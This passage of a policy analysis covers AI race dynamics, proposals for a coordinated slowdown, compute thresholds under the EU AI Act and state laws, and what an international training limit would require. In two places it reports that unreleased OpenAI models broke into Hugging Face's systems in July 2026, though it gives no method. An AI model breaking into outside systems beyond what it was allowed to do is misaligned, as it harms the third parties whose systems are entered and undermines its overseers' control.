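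Dean's assumptions about research fit the evidence less well. He assumed that OpenAI put 40 percent of its 2024 compute into training runs and 4 percent into experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 7 percent of spending, and that experiments and other research took most of the rest. The categories don't match exactly, but if experiments already used a large share of compute, there is less room to speed up research by moving more compute into them.

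### Slowing down only when ahead

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes as much care over safety as its lead allows. But significant leads have become rare. No model now stays at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for more than a few months, and Anthropic was only third in computing capacity at the end of 2025. Having few frontier developers doesn't make development safer if they are this closely matched.

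A lead may not be worth much during a pause either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rivals and calculates the front-runner's chance of winning if both pause. That chance gets closer to 50 percent as the technology becomes more uncertain, however large the lead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two firms can sometimes slow down without either having a lead. Unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, these can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single hazard rate:

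- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms can't sustain a slowdown.
- Between that value and (1 − g) × α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research.
- Above (1 − g) × α, they can keep pace with safety research, and racing regardless of the circumstances no longer makes sense for both.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm starts slightly ahead. That firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it waits. If it expects the rival to race regardless, it races, because waiting would leave it about 1.5 percent worse off.

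### Slowing down together

In September 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the call. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists three parts to the proposal: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

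The call is compatible with Anthropic's February policy, because a company that won't pause alone unless it has a lead may still want to pause if its rivals do too.

The small number of leading firms probably made this easier. The four executives run developers that had about 84 percent of the five largest American developers' capacity at the end of 2025. Five companies also form only ten pairs of rivals that need to reassure each other, compared with 78 pairs among thirteen companies. Trust is harder in a larger group too. If a company thinks each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them will is 66 percent with four rivals and 28 percent with twelve.

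But the field was just as small in January, when Hassabis said he would probably support a pause if everyone else paused. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, and the next month his company weakened its own pledge. Something other than the number of firms must have changed by September. A plausible explanation is that developers saw more danger after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, since higher risk favours a slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Many employees were worried too, and in July 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

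Support from four executives also does not amount to a slowdown. Anthropic's and OpenAI's specific commitments concerned evaluators, not a limit on how fast they develop AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). One unwilling developer among the five could keep the others racing, and even support from all five would leave out the Chinese developers.

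The evaluators could still be useful. When firms can hide their progress until they release a model, a firm that breaks an agreement can build a lead before anyone notices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that lead is the delay in detection multiplied by 1 − g. With a six-month delay and g at one half, the lead equals three months of development at full speed. Evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the delay and so reduce the gain from cheating. They would also provide timely information about rivals' behaviour, which compute shares do not.

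### Too much power or too little control?

Reducing the number of developers has drawbacks that race models leave out. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and in Polborn's model a single developer is more careful than several competing ones. But these models include only the competitors' own gains and losses, so a company that safely builds an extremely powerful AI and uses it to dominate everyone else counts as a success.

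The number of developers at the frontier matters most for that concern, because only a developer with comparable systems could easily expose or resist another's misuse of them. In May 2026, four developers were within 5 points of the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That may be enough for them to check one another now. If AI greatly accelerated research, as in the AI 2027 scenario, a rival three months behind might no longer be much of a check on the leader.

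Chip owners also have power over AI development, because they can cut a developer off. By Epoch AI's count, five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Two of them, Google and Meta, are also among the five largest American developers, so the two groups together include eight companies. Power is therefore spread more widely than the number of developers suggests, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on companies that may want to limit them.

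A coordinated slowdown could make concentration worse. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly address this concern by arguing that adding a cautious developer can sometimes reduce the danger. A public project that put safety first could encourage private firms to slow down, and it would add an organisation to the frontier. But it would also give a government more power over the technology.

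The opposite worry is that too many developers would spread dangerous capabilities. The number of developers within about a year of the frontier is more useful for judging this risk, because a capability becomes widely available only when followers reach it. Nine developers, including the leaders, were that close in May 2026. A merger between two of the leaders would leave Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek just as close behind. If any developer releases a dangerous model with open weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it, so dangerous capabilities could spread even if there were only two or three followers.

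Followers also limit how long the leaders could pause without losing their lead. Chinese models have taken seven months on average to reach the American frontier, so a pause much longer than that might hand the lead to developers who had never agreed to it. Catching up might take longer if the leaders stopped producing new methods and models to learn from. A count of frontier developers therefore includes those who would have to agree at the start, but developers a year behind would also have to join for the pause to last.

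## What can regulators and negotiators do with these numbers?

Regulators already use training compute to decide which AI developers to supervise most closely. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26. By Epoch AI's estimates, thirteen developers have passed the lower threshold and at least two the higher one. Regulators can use these counts to help choose a threshold, and negotiators can use them to draft a first list of parties to an agreement. The counts are a poor guide to which developer is most dangerous. An international limit on training would also have to cover companies and countries that are missing from a count of the largest runs.

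### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, usually the developer, must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 52 of the Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run, since they have to reserve the chips by then.

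A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced models. Safety measures aren't grounds for contesting it, and the obligations continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The legal standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it.

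The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, and governments have asked it to. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt France's Mistral, whose largest known training run used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

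*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Amendments that took effect in July delayed other parts of the Act, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still listed the duties on general-purpose models and the power to fine as applicable in November.

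California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's 2025 version relied on the cost of the compute, but the amended act uses the same compute and revenue tests as SB 53.

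| Rule | Compute test | Status in late 2026 | Developers above it, by Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 | 13 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Applies since January 2026 | 2, possibly 5 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 | 2, possibly 5 |
| US reporting order (2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or a very large cluster | Revoked in January 2025 | 0 when revoked |
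| AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10^26 FLOP, for models with private weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 | About 2 when withdrawn |

The last two rows are federal rules that the Trump administration dropped. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision. When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version in September 2024, it estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Epoch AI dates the first known model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025, so any companies included in that estimate must have qualified through clusters, planned runs or undisclosed models. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have restricted the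 transfer of the largest closed models to other countries.

### How many companies does the EU cover?

Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk obligations. Epoch AI's count of thirteen developers falls within that range, but the two figures count different things, and the range was a planning assumption.

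Epoch AI lists models from anywhere in the world, such as Aramco's Metabrain and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, whether or not Europeans can use them. The AI Act applies to foreign developers only if someone places their model on the EU market, and a developer can avoid that by clearly excluding the EU.

Whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply also depends on the type of model. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning thought it unclear whether the Act would treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. The guidelines published that July generally include any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or produce images or video from text, so OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo probably qualify. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather doesn't qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

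Release dates matter more for now. According to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Epoch AI's list of 33 models ends in mid-2025, so nearly all have this extra time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models that don't get the delay, but a developer like Inflection AI may have no models that the rules cover yet.

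The Commission also counts modified models differently. A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, so another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, even though that amount exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. When a developer builds on its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, they are one model under the guidelines and two on Epoch AI's list. This changes the number of models but not the number of developers.

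Far more companies make general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received one because they had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks. This count includes only companies that had done neither, so the total number of providers must be higher.

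### Where should the threshold be?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because a threshold of 10^25 would strain the regulator's capacity and include older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

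Epoch AI's list suggests that the recommended threshold of 10^26 would have been too high in mid-2025. Only two models had an estimate above it, and even if all eight models without an estimate had passed it, the total would have been ten. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have included between 6 and 14 models, and one of 2 × 10^25 between 16 and 24. Forecasts put the number of models above 10^26 at about 24 to 30 by the end of 2026, so within eighteen months the recommended threshold may go from covering too few models to covering too many.

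Erben and colleagues therefore also consider a threshold, reviewed twice a year, that stays a factor of ten below the largest known run. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which five developers are known to have reached. But public estimates include no larger run since July 2025, so a threshold based on them would have stopped rising when developers stopped disclosing their training compute. Regulators would have to base it on confidential reports instead.

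A regulator that wants to examine only the leading models has to raise its compute threshold as training runs grow. But if it wants to examine every model with a certain dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold over time, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same performance.

### What does the revenue test add?

California and New York combine a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a revenue threshold of $500 million. xAI and Anthropic have known training runs above the compute threshold, and OpenAI, Google and Meta may have passed it too. All five easily exceed the revenue threshold, xAI because the revenue of affiliated companies such as SpaceX counts. For now, the revenue test excludes none of the largest American developers.

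The test also differs from the revenue measures economists use to study competition in AI, because it counts a company's entire revenue. Meta would pass the test on its advertising revenue alone, even if it gave away every model. In effect, the test separates companies that can afford a compliance department from those that can't, which is sensible if the goal is to spare small firms.

California's revenue test could miss a new developer that raises billions from investors and trains a huge model before it has much to sell. That company might be as capable as Anthropic, yet the state would not require it to publish a safety framework. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, which can be badly out of date for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

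In the EU, a model with little training compute may still be designated because of its reach. The Commission can consider, for example, whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. California's revenue test, by contrast, can only reduce the number of developers that face the strictest duties, because a developer must pass both tests to face them. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission, proposes a way to measure reach, partly because some harms, such as those from biased answers, become more serious when many people use a model.

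### Does compute work as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as a first filter. A developer can calculate it before training starts, an outsider can check it without seeing the model, and only well-funded developers use a lot of it. They don't claim that compute measures risk. They think a threshold should trigger notification and closer examination, and regulators should use evaluations of the model to decide what safety measures it needs.

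We can test the filter against the nine developers that were within about a year of the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in May 2026. Seven had a known run above 10^25 FLOP, but Moonshot and DeepSeek did not. Six developers outside the nine had also passed the threshold, though some of them may lack a recent score.

For a first filter, the six extra developers are a minor problem, because the Commission can drop a model after examining it. The two missing developers are a more serious problem, because nothing prompts anyone to examine their models. The Commission can designate models individually, which reduces this problem, but it has to notice them first. A 10^26 filter is worse because it misses every Chinese developer with a published estimate. It still includes most of the companies that set new records, which supports Heim and Koessler's narrower claim.

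Hooker (2024) objects in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and developers can improve a model after pretraining or let it use more compute when it answers. She also argues that policymakers have no good basis for predicting which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute, so a fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations is close to arbitrary.

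Evidence from later models has mostly supported the first part of her argument. Anyone who used training compute to rank the leading models by danger in August 2025 would have put Grok 4 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Her objections are weaker against using compute as a filter, because a filter doesn't need to correctly rank the models above its threshold.

The two sides are also closer than they first appear. Hooker recommends thresholds that move with the field and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. Heim co-wrote the 2025 study, which considers a moving threshold and acknowledges that pretraining compute has become a weaker guide to capability. They still disagree, mainly about how much a regulator should rely on compute while it develops better tests.

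### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating developers by company characteristics, such as spending on AI research and development. They argue that many risks depend on how a company behaves across all its models, including those it uses only internally. A company-based rule also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one.

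Because such a rule would apply to OpenAI as a company, it would have avoided a legal question raised by the events of July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release. The Commission does count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU, but it isn't clear that a model in a test environment would qualify.

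Regulators could use computing capacity as the trigger. All five developers in Epoch AI's capacity estimates had more than 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and chips are harder to hide than models. But it is difficult to determine how many of a company's chips its AI lab uses. Epoch AI had to guess the share for Google and Meta, and a legal threshold would give both companies a reason to argue for a low one. Counting all of a company's chips would avoid that argument, but it would also cover cloud companies such as Oracle that mostly rent theirs out.

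Basing a company threshold on capacity or spending doesn't solve the problem of efficient followers. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary technology firms might well exempt Moonshot and DeepSeek too. California's law is already partly company-based, because a large developer's safety framework covers how the company manages risk, but the law still applies only to developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP.

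### Who signed the White House accord?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. All of them except Nvidia are in Epoch AI's capacity estimates, and those five developers together used about 38 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP in 2024, but it matters more because it supplies most of the other companies' chips.

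The list is nearly ideal if the aim was to bring in the American companies most able to train a leading model. It leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which are three of the five largest owners of AI compute and together held roughly a third of the world's total. These companies could help enforce an agreement, since they can see how much capacity a customer is using and can withdraw it. No Chinese developer signed, so the list is also missing four of the nine developers that were within about a year of the frontier in May.

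The accord has good coverage, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord doesn't limit training compute, so a signatory could make its largest run ten times larger without violating it.

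### Who would have to join an international limit?

A binding limit on training would need states as well as companies, and the list depends heavily on the level of the limit.

| Limit (FLOP) | Developers with a known run at or above it | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2, probably 3 | United States |
| 5 × 10^25 | 5 | United States |
| 10^25 | 13 | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia |
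| 5 × 10^24 | At least 15 | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia |

China would have to be a party to any limit on frontier training from the start, even though the first two rows, read literally, suggest that the United States could impose one alone. The table covers only what developers have already done, and a limit has to restrain what they could do next. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed. Chinese companies own the equivalent of about a million H100s, enough in principle for more than thirty such runs at once. Those chips are spread over many companies and sites, and most are needed for other work, but China could clearly fill the gap if only American developers stopped.

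France and Saudi Arabia are each on the list because of one developer. Those developers are far from the frontier, so an agreement could probably begin without either country. The Netherlands and Taiwan may matter more, though neither has a developer in the table. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch, and TSMC, which makes the chips, is Taiwanese, so the two countries' cooperation would make a limit easier to enforce.

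The list of developers above 10^26 FLOP will probably grow more slowly than the list above 10^25 did. OpenAI was the only developer known to have passed 10^25 in March 2023, and there were twelve a little over two years later. xAI passed 10^26 in February 2025, so the same pace would put about twelve developers above it by mid-2027. But a run of 10^26 takes ten times as much arithmetic as one of 10^25, while chip performance per dollar has improved by only 49 percent a year, or 2.2-fold in two years. Each newcomer would therefore have to pay about four and a half times as much as its counterpart at 10^25 did two years earlier.

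A lower limit would be much harder to police. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes only about 2,900 H100s, less than 0.02 percent of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. At $36,000 each, including servers and networking, they would cost about $105 million. If chips keep improving at the same rate, an equivalent cluster will cost about $32 million three years later, which many companies and almost every government could afford.

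Better training methods also weaken a fixed limit over time. If training becomes 2.8 times as efficient each year, as one estimate for language models suggests, the limit has to fall tenfold about every two years and three months to keep capability at the same level. Negotiators could schedule reductions in advance, or restrict research that makes training more efficient, though that research is far harder to observe than a data center. A limit meant to stop only the largest runs would need fewer parties to agree, but developers behind the frontier could keep catching up while staying under it.

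### What would better data require?

Companies have much of the missing information. In the EU, a provider whose model passes the threshold has to report its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. That is far more precise than Epoch AI's estimates for closed models. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. If the list also placed each model in a broad band, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP or above 10^26, outsiders could count the developers at each level without learning much about how anyone trains a model.

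Regulators would still need to check what developers report. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and training data. For Llama 3.1-405B, the size and data Meta reported give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported about 30.8 million H100-hours, which would give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the chips' maximum 16-bit speed. The two estimates agree if the chips ran at about 35 percent of that speed, which is normal for a large run. If they had agreed only at 5 or 90 percent, a regulator would have had good reason to question the report.

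Unreported runs are harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This would catch some false reports, but it would also flag honest developers with better methods. The study's other suggestions don't depend on performance. Cloud companies could verify the identity of customers who rent a lot of compute, regulators could keep a register of large clusters, and employees could report violations through a protected channel.

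A register of clusters would also improve estimates of capacity, especially if it recorded who used the chips as well as who owned them. The revoked American order would have collected some of this information. Auditors could collect the rest by checking how many chips a developer uses and how it divides them between training, experiments and serving customers. Only Google and Meta can supply the internal figures that Epoch AI had to guess. The auditors in the White House accord would be in a good position to ask for them, but they would need a company's consent to publish even a total.

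Regulators also need people who can interpret the data, and they need the legal power to obtain it. The European Commission says it has appointed a scientific panel whose expertise includes measuring compute. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The Commission can demand documents from developers, but Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act lets it obtain cloud companies' records or require those companies to verify their customers. Most of these checks would also require governments to cooperate, because a developer in one country can rent chips in another.
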